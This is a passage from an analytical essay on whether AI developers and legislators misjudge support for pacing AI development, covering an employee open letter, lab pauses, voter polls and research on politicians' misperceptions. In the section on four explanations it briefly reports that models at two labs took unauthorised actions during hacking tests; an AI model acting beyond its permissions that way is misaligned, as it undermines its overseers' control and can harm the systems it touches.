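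Other comments suggest that insiders already knew how worried their colleagues were. Jon Wolverton, also at Google, wrote that most industry leaders see an "uncomfortably high probability" of things going terribly wrong. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four, and that outsiders didn't realise this. These comments come from a few volunteers writing for the public, but NLP researchers in 2022 also predicted quite accurately how many of their colleagues thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

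The number of signatures after publication is more informative. On 28 July, someone who supported the request but thought hardly anyone else did could see that more than 1,100 others had signed and that two of the largest employers approved. If many people had been in that position, the number of signatures should have risen sharply. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in early September, about 15% more than on launch day.

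More employees could have signed. Mowshowitz cites estimates, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the launch, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are a poor measure of actual support. If only one supporter in five signed, about half of Anthropic's staff supported the request. But the other four would then need a reason for not signing that still applied after the names were published. They may have been busy, disliked open letters, or thought the US government would ignore this one.

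The slow growth isn't conclusive, because the organisers may have approached most of the likely signatories before the launch. Some people also had something to fear besides being alone. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 stayed anonymous, and many of them worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed under his own name. They may have worried about journalists, friends or future employers. Colleagues who read the list would learn that other people had signed without learning their names.

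The signatures also show support only for a fairly mild proposal. The Decoder notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause and that the signatories disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace wasn't yet dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed because he would rather have a plan than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. Mowshowitz believes the organisers would have lost many signatures if the letter had used the word "stop". An employee who wanted to stop and guessed that most of her colleagues did not could therefore have been right, and the letter is not evidence against her guess.

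A survey that measured the perception gap among employees before 28 July would be better evidence than any of this. Without one, the signatures show that some support existed, but not that anyone had underestimated it.

### Four explanations

The companies' calls for pacing in 2026 have at least four possible explanations, which lead to different expectations about what the companies would do afterwards.

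| Explanation | What one would expect next | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies discovered that their rivals shared their worry | Joint delays and larger safety budgets, without new laws | OpenAI matched one commitment at once, but Amodei was still asking for legislation in November |
| Companies already understood the race they were in | Requests for rules that bind everyone, and little delay by any company alone | Both companies asked for government help, but both also paused some training |
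| The summer's events changed people's minds | Delays soon after the incidents, aimed at what had gone wrong | Both companies paused some training while they investigated |
| The statements cost nothing | No change in spending or release plans | Anthropic went on preparing to sell shares, but also gave outside evaluators access |

Altman's quick reply is the best evidence that companies had been misjudging each other. One company made a commitment and another matched it within hours, much as a developer in an assurance game would once it expected others to join. But Amodei had little reason to be surprised, because OpenAI had endorsed the letter six weeks earlier and Altman said his company was already discussing pacing. The commitment was also to let evaluators in, not to delay anything. If mutual ignorance had been the main obstacle to a joint delay, arranging one should have been much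 easier after 12 September, but two months later Amodei was proposing speed limits to legislators.

Perhaps that conclusion is premature. Antitrust law may have blocked a joint delay even between companies that trusted each other, and two months is a short time to negotiate one. Both companies might also have been right about each other but wrong about Google, Meta or developers in China.

An accurately perceived race fits the events of February and June better. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause unilaterally and then asked for a pause that would cover everyone. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, similarly reported that the people building AI increasingly agreed that progress might have to slow down, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Despite the headline, this could equally be an assurance game, in which each lab would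 be willing to slow down if the others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would still want to speed ahead. Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he thinks Anthropic would keep its side of an agreement. It is harder to say whether he would still think so with a rival a month behind and investors waiting.

Both companies did pause briefly on their own, which is a problem for this explanation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in part of the training of its latest models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Fortune attributed the pauses partly to the concerns behind the July letter, and added that both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same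 time. A company may be able to tolerate a delay of a few weeks on its own. If so, the claim that no company can delay alone holds only for longer delays, and the six weeks of testing that an engineer might want could be short enough to do alone or too long.

The incidents explain these pauses most directly. Both companies had models that took unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability, and both could decide to pause and investigate without knowing what their rivals wanted. OpenAI's language also changed, from expecting in July that pacing might be necessary in the future to Altman agreeing by September that it was needed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its report on the Hugging Face attack between those two statements.

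However, the incidents can't be the full explanation, since Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, before the attack. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is the speed of progress, which several signatories of the letter also cite. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier, but now gave instructions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ran his experiments. People who changed their minds after seeing this progress had no hidden preference for slowing down beforehand, so nobody could have underestimated it.

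The companies may also have meant little by what they said. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei is very concerned but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators will achieve much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

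Karpf's point about who is winning affects how much rivals should believe one another. In the ten-developer assurance game, a developer that plans to release on time gains nothing by persuading the others to delay, so it has no reason to lie about its plans. If developers do better by releasing alone, each wants its rivals to delay and will say whatever encourages them to. A leading company may also like an agreement that keeps companies in their current order. Altman therefore couldn't learn much about Anthropic's willingness to delay from the essay alone. Access for evaluators is more useful to him because they could notice if Anthropic secretly sped up.

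The statements did involve some sacrifice. Anthropic let evaluators in, and the pauses used up time that both companies could have spent on training. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned in September, but his resignation is evidence of his own preferences rather than the company's.

Budgets would help distinguish between these explanations. If companies had been holding back on safety because of what they believed about their rivals, the share of staff and computing power they devote to it should have risen after July, including at companies that had no incident of their own. If the incidents were responsible, the increase should be concentrated at OpenAI and Anthropic and in the kind of work that would have prevented those incidents. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing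 risks and informing the public about them, but that could mean 10% or 40%, so it doesn't show whether the share changed after July.

Mowshowitz suggests that companies may also misjudge their own interests. He thinks that all the labs invest far too little in making models safe and reliable, and that each would sell more if it invested more, whatever its rivals did. If he is right, companies would make at least some of the extra investment once they noticed they were losing money without it, even with no better information about rivals and no binding agreement.

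Mistaken beliefs about what recruits value may even have increased safety work. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to think recruits care about it more than they do. A company that adopted a safety practice for this reason would have overestimated support for safety, and it might drop the practice if it learned of its mistake.

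## Whether legislators misjudge what voters want from AI policy

The speed limits that Amodei proposed would need legislators' votes, and legislators usually consider their constituents when they vote. A legislator who underestimates her constituents' support for AI rules may oppose a bill that most of them want.

There appears to be no published study in which legislators or their staff estimated public support for AI rules. The available evidence consists of voter polls, surveys of officials' own views, and research on how well politicians judge public opinion on other issues.

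### What voters say they want

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 held this view, while 8% said the government had done too much and 26% said about the right amount. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little", as did 43% of even the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

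The question doesn't measure how much more regulation people want. Someone who wants labels on fake videos and someone who wants to halt AI development could both answer "too little".

Legislators also answer to a district rather than the whole country. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 20,000 voters in 28 of the most competitive congressional districts. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) reports the results for Colorado's 8th, where 80% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans supported a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules. The same percentages wanted new AI programs to pass a government-designed test before release. A representative who assumed that only half of the district's Republicans wanted such a test would underestimate their support by 34 points.

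Voters seem less keen on government involvement when asked other questions. In April 2026, the polling company Verasight published *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, a survey of 2,840 registered voters. It found that 57% thought the government should regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% preferred very little. But when asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% chose the companies that develop AI, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. A legislator would therefore be right to think that most voters want significant regulation but don't want the government to be mainly responsible for AI safety.

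### Why a majority can carry little weight

Voters may support AI rules without caring much about them. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, only 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI, as the country's most important problem in September 2026. An economic problem was named by 31%, and the government or poor leadership by 30%.

AI seems much more important when pollsters ask about it directly. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The two results are compatible, because a voter can sincerely call AI rules urgent when asked and still choose her representative based on petrol prices.

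Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 65,000 want AI rules and 8,000 oppose them. Only 1% of the supporters would vote against their representative if she opposed the rules, but 10% of the opponents would if she backed them, perhaps because they work for AI companies. She would lose 650 votes by opposing the rules and 800 by backing them. She could know all of these numbers and still side with the minority, so a poll showing 65% support wouldn't change her mind. She might back the rules if 1.5% of supporters would vote against her, since she would then lose 975 votes by opposing them.

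A legislator could therefore be right about how many voters want AI rules but wrong about how many would base their vote on the issue. The second mistake might matter more, and a study that measured only support for the rules would miss it.

The November 2026 midterm elections showed that an issue connected with AI can influence how people vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were a major factor for over half of voters. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. However, voters could call several issues major factors, and about nine in ten said this of government corruption and of the cost of living. When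 they had to pick one issue from a list, they chose the economy most often (CBS News, 2026).

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centre construction. In the article's own August poll of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A legislator who took the ballot results as a demand for safety testing could overestimate that demand, even though polls that ask about testing directly find strong support for it.

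Some politicians changed position as opposition to data centres grew. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost his election. His reversal doesn't show that he had misjudged Texans earlier, because public opinion had also changed. Other Republicans had to weigh local opposition against loyalty to President Trump, who strongly supported building data centres, so they might have disappointed their voters even if they knew what those voters wanted.

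### Thinking voters are more conservative than they are

Research on other issues suggests that many politicians misjudge their voters. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They compared the politicians' 11,803 estimates of opinion in their own districts, covering nine issues, with estimates based on large public surveys. The 2014 public survey had 56,200 respondents.

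Politicians from both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were. On gun control, the error was more than 20 percentage points. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought, on average, that their constituents opposed it by three to one. Unsure politicians answering 50% couldn't have produced that result.

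Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may overestimate how conservative the public is because they hear more from Republicans. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative's office to express an opinion. In earlier decades, when contact was more balanced, politicians did not seem to make the same error. They therefore caution that the error could shrink or even reverse. Most politicians surveyed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also thought the public was more conservative than it was, but their errors on immigration went in both directions.

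If opposing new rules for business counts as the conservative position, legislators might underestimate support for AI regulation. An error of 20 points would make 65% support look like 45%. But AI doesn't yet divide voters neatly into left and right. In Colorado's 8th district, Republicans were slightly more supportive of a new agency than Democrats were. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas, Republicans and Democrats differed least on AI regulation.

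If AI rules become a cause of one party, legislators may start to misjudge support for them, as they misjudged support for gun control. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff (2025) used a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how partisanship takes hold on a new issue such as AI.

The contact explanation could apply to AI even without a partisan divide. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, which businesses and several state leaders sharply criticized. In 2026 the state passed a successor that its backers presented as a fix. A Colorado legislator who heard mostly from companies could easily have concluded that voters disliked the first law. Contact could also have the opposite effect. In Verasight's survey, 71% of people who had voted in a 2024 primary wanted significant regulation, compared with 57% of all respondents.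 If primary voters also write most of the letters to legislators, a legislator who took them as typical would overestimate support for significant regulation by 14 points.

### Assuming that voters agree or disagree with oneself

Politically influential people who don't hold office seem to make a different mistake. The political scientist Alexander Furnas described his research with Tim LaPira in the podcast episode *Elites misperceive the public* (Grossmann, 2024). They asked federal officials, lobbyists, judges' clerks, political journalists and others whether they supported each of ten policies and what percentage of the public did. Respondents overestimated public support by about 12 points for policies they strongly favoured and underestimated it by about 12 points for policies they strongly opposed. This is the false consensus effect again, and it was about equally strong across parties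 and professions.

With errors of this size, a strong supporter of a proposal with 65% support would guess 77%, and a strong opponent would guess 53%. Both would still know that most people were in favour. If support were 55%, the opponent would guess 43% and wrongly think the majority was on her side. Such projection is therefore most likely to mislead officials about closely contested AI policies, and less likely to hide support as broad as that for testing in Colorado's 8th district.

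If officials project their own views onto voters, their average error depends on what those views are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz and colleagues, 2025) reports that local officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% in a 2022 survey to 74% in a 2023 survey, after ChatGPT became widely known. If 74% of officials strongly favoured a policy, the other 26% strongly opposed it, and all of them projected as Furnas's respondents did, their average guess of voters' support would be about 6 points too high. Most officials probably feel less strongly, so the real error would be smaller.

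British politicians also seemed to favour caution in 2023. In a YouGov survey of Members of Parliament, 45% thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed, according to the news site DIGIT. In introducing AI, 60% put safety first and 14% put innovation and growth first. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The British public leans the same way, so an MP who assumed that voters shared her caution would often have been right. In a later survey, about seven in ten people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*.

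These surveys are old by the standards of AI, and more recent evidence on officials' views is weak. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026) reported that 57% of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules. HillFaith, a religious ministry to congressional staff, gave no sample size in its press release, and the survey asked who should make the rules, not how strict they should be. The campaign group ControlAI keeps its own count of UK lawmakers who support its proposals, but it has tried to persuade these lawmakers, so the count can't show what lawmakers in general want or what they think voters want.

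Projection also doesn't explain every error Furnas found. Both Democrats and Republicans in his study underestimated support for a wealth tax and overestimated support for a carbon tax. Errors about support for AI rules could easily be another exception.

In foreign policy, influential people tend to overestimate how much the public disagrees with them. Seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024 covered 13,687 American adults and 4,852 foreign policy leaders, including officials, academics and journalists. Researchers compared the public's answers with some of the leaders' estimates of public opinion. The leaders consistently underestimated public support for engaging with the rest of the world, and seemed to rely on a stereotype of ordinary Americans as isolationists. This fits a theory from social psychology that people project their own views onto those they consider similar and use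 stereotypes to judge the views of those they consider different.

An official with this stereotype might wrongly assume that voters would reject an international agreement on AI. In the poll reported by Fox News, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. If she guessed that 30% favoured coordination, she would think most voters opposed it when they were about evenly divided.

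On domestic AI rules, an expert's error would depend on how they stereotype voters. They may underestimate support for safety tests if they think voters are too busy to care about AI, or overestimate it if they think voters fear any new technology. Experts of both kinds could believe, like the colleagues Critch complained about, that ordinary people don't understand the problem.

Asking legislators for their own views as well as their estimates would help show which of these mistakes they make. If legislators for and against a testing law both guessed 45% when actual support was 80%, projection couldn't be the main cause. It probably would be if those in favor guessed 90% and those against guessed 60%. The Maryland survey already provides figures for 28 districts, but each has only one House member, so researchers would also need to ask candidates, staff and state legislators, and compare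 each person's answers with opinion in the area they represent.

### Whether legislators would use better information

The experiments that corrected people's beliefs about climate change showed the true figure to every participant assigned to see it. Getting legislators to look at such information is much harder. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

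Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. Some may, but others may have been busy, thought they already knew their districts, or doubted a survey by strangers. Even at the higher of the two studies' opening rates, only about 260 of the 2,346 legislators would have opened the dashboard, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Legislators have responded to information when it reached them in other ways. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* reports a survey experiment with 534 state legislators, who greatly overestimated how many of the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices. Those who saw accurate figures became less supportive of such practices themselves, though the experiment measured only their survey answers, not how they voted.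 In a Swiss experiment, 2,917 local elected officials predicted the results of two referendums in their constituencies. Prompting them to think about the whole electorate, rather than whoever came to mind most easily, made them 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to predict the majority correctly.

Correcting politicians' mistaken beliefs about their constituents doesn't always change the politicians' positions. Adam Thal, another guest on Grossmann's podcast, found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial difficulties, but that correcting the error did little to change the politicians' opinions. But Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll, or a few dozen calls from constituents, changed how legislators voted.

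Calls may work partly because they show how much people care. Constituents who phone about a bill are more likely than most to remember how their representative voted. In the example of the district with 100,000 voters, calls might persuade the legislator that 1.5% of supporters, rather than 1%, would base their vote on the issue. That would be enough to change her decision, even if her estimate of total support stayed the same.

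Personal stories may also help. Schiff and Schiff tested how US state legislators responded to different ways of presenting AI, and found stories as persuasive as expert information (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They didn't compare stories with polls, so it's unclear whether a legislator would pay more attention to one worried parent or to a survey of 20,000 voters.

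Thirty calls from voters who want safety testing might therefore help a bill more than a dashboard showing 80% support. But thirty calls from employees of an AI company could hurt it just as much, and a legislator who heard only from them might end up with a less accurate idea of what her district wants.
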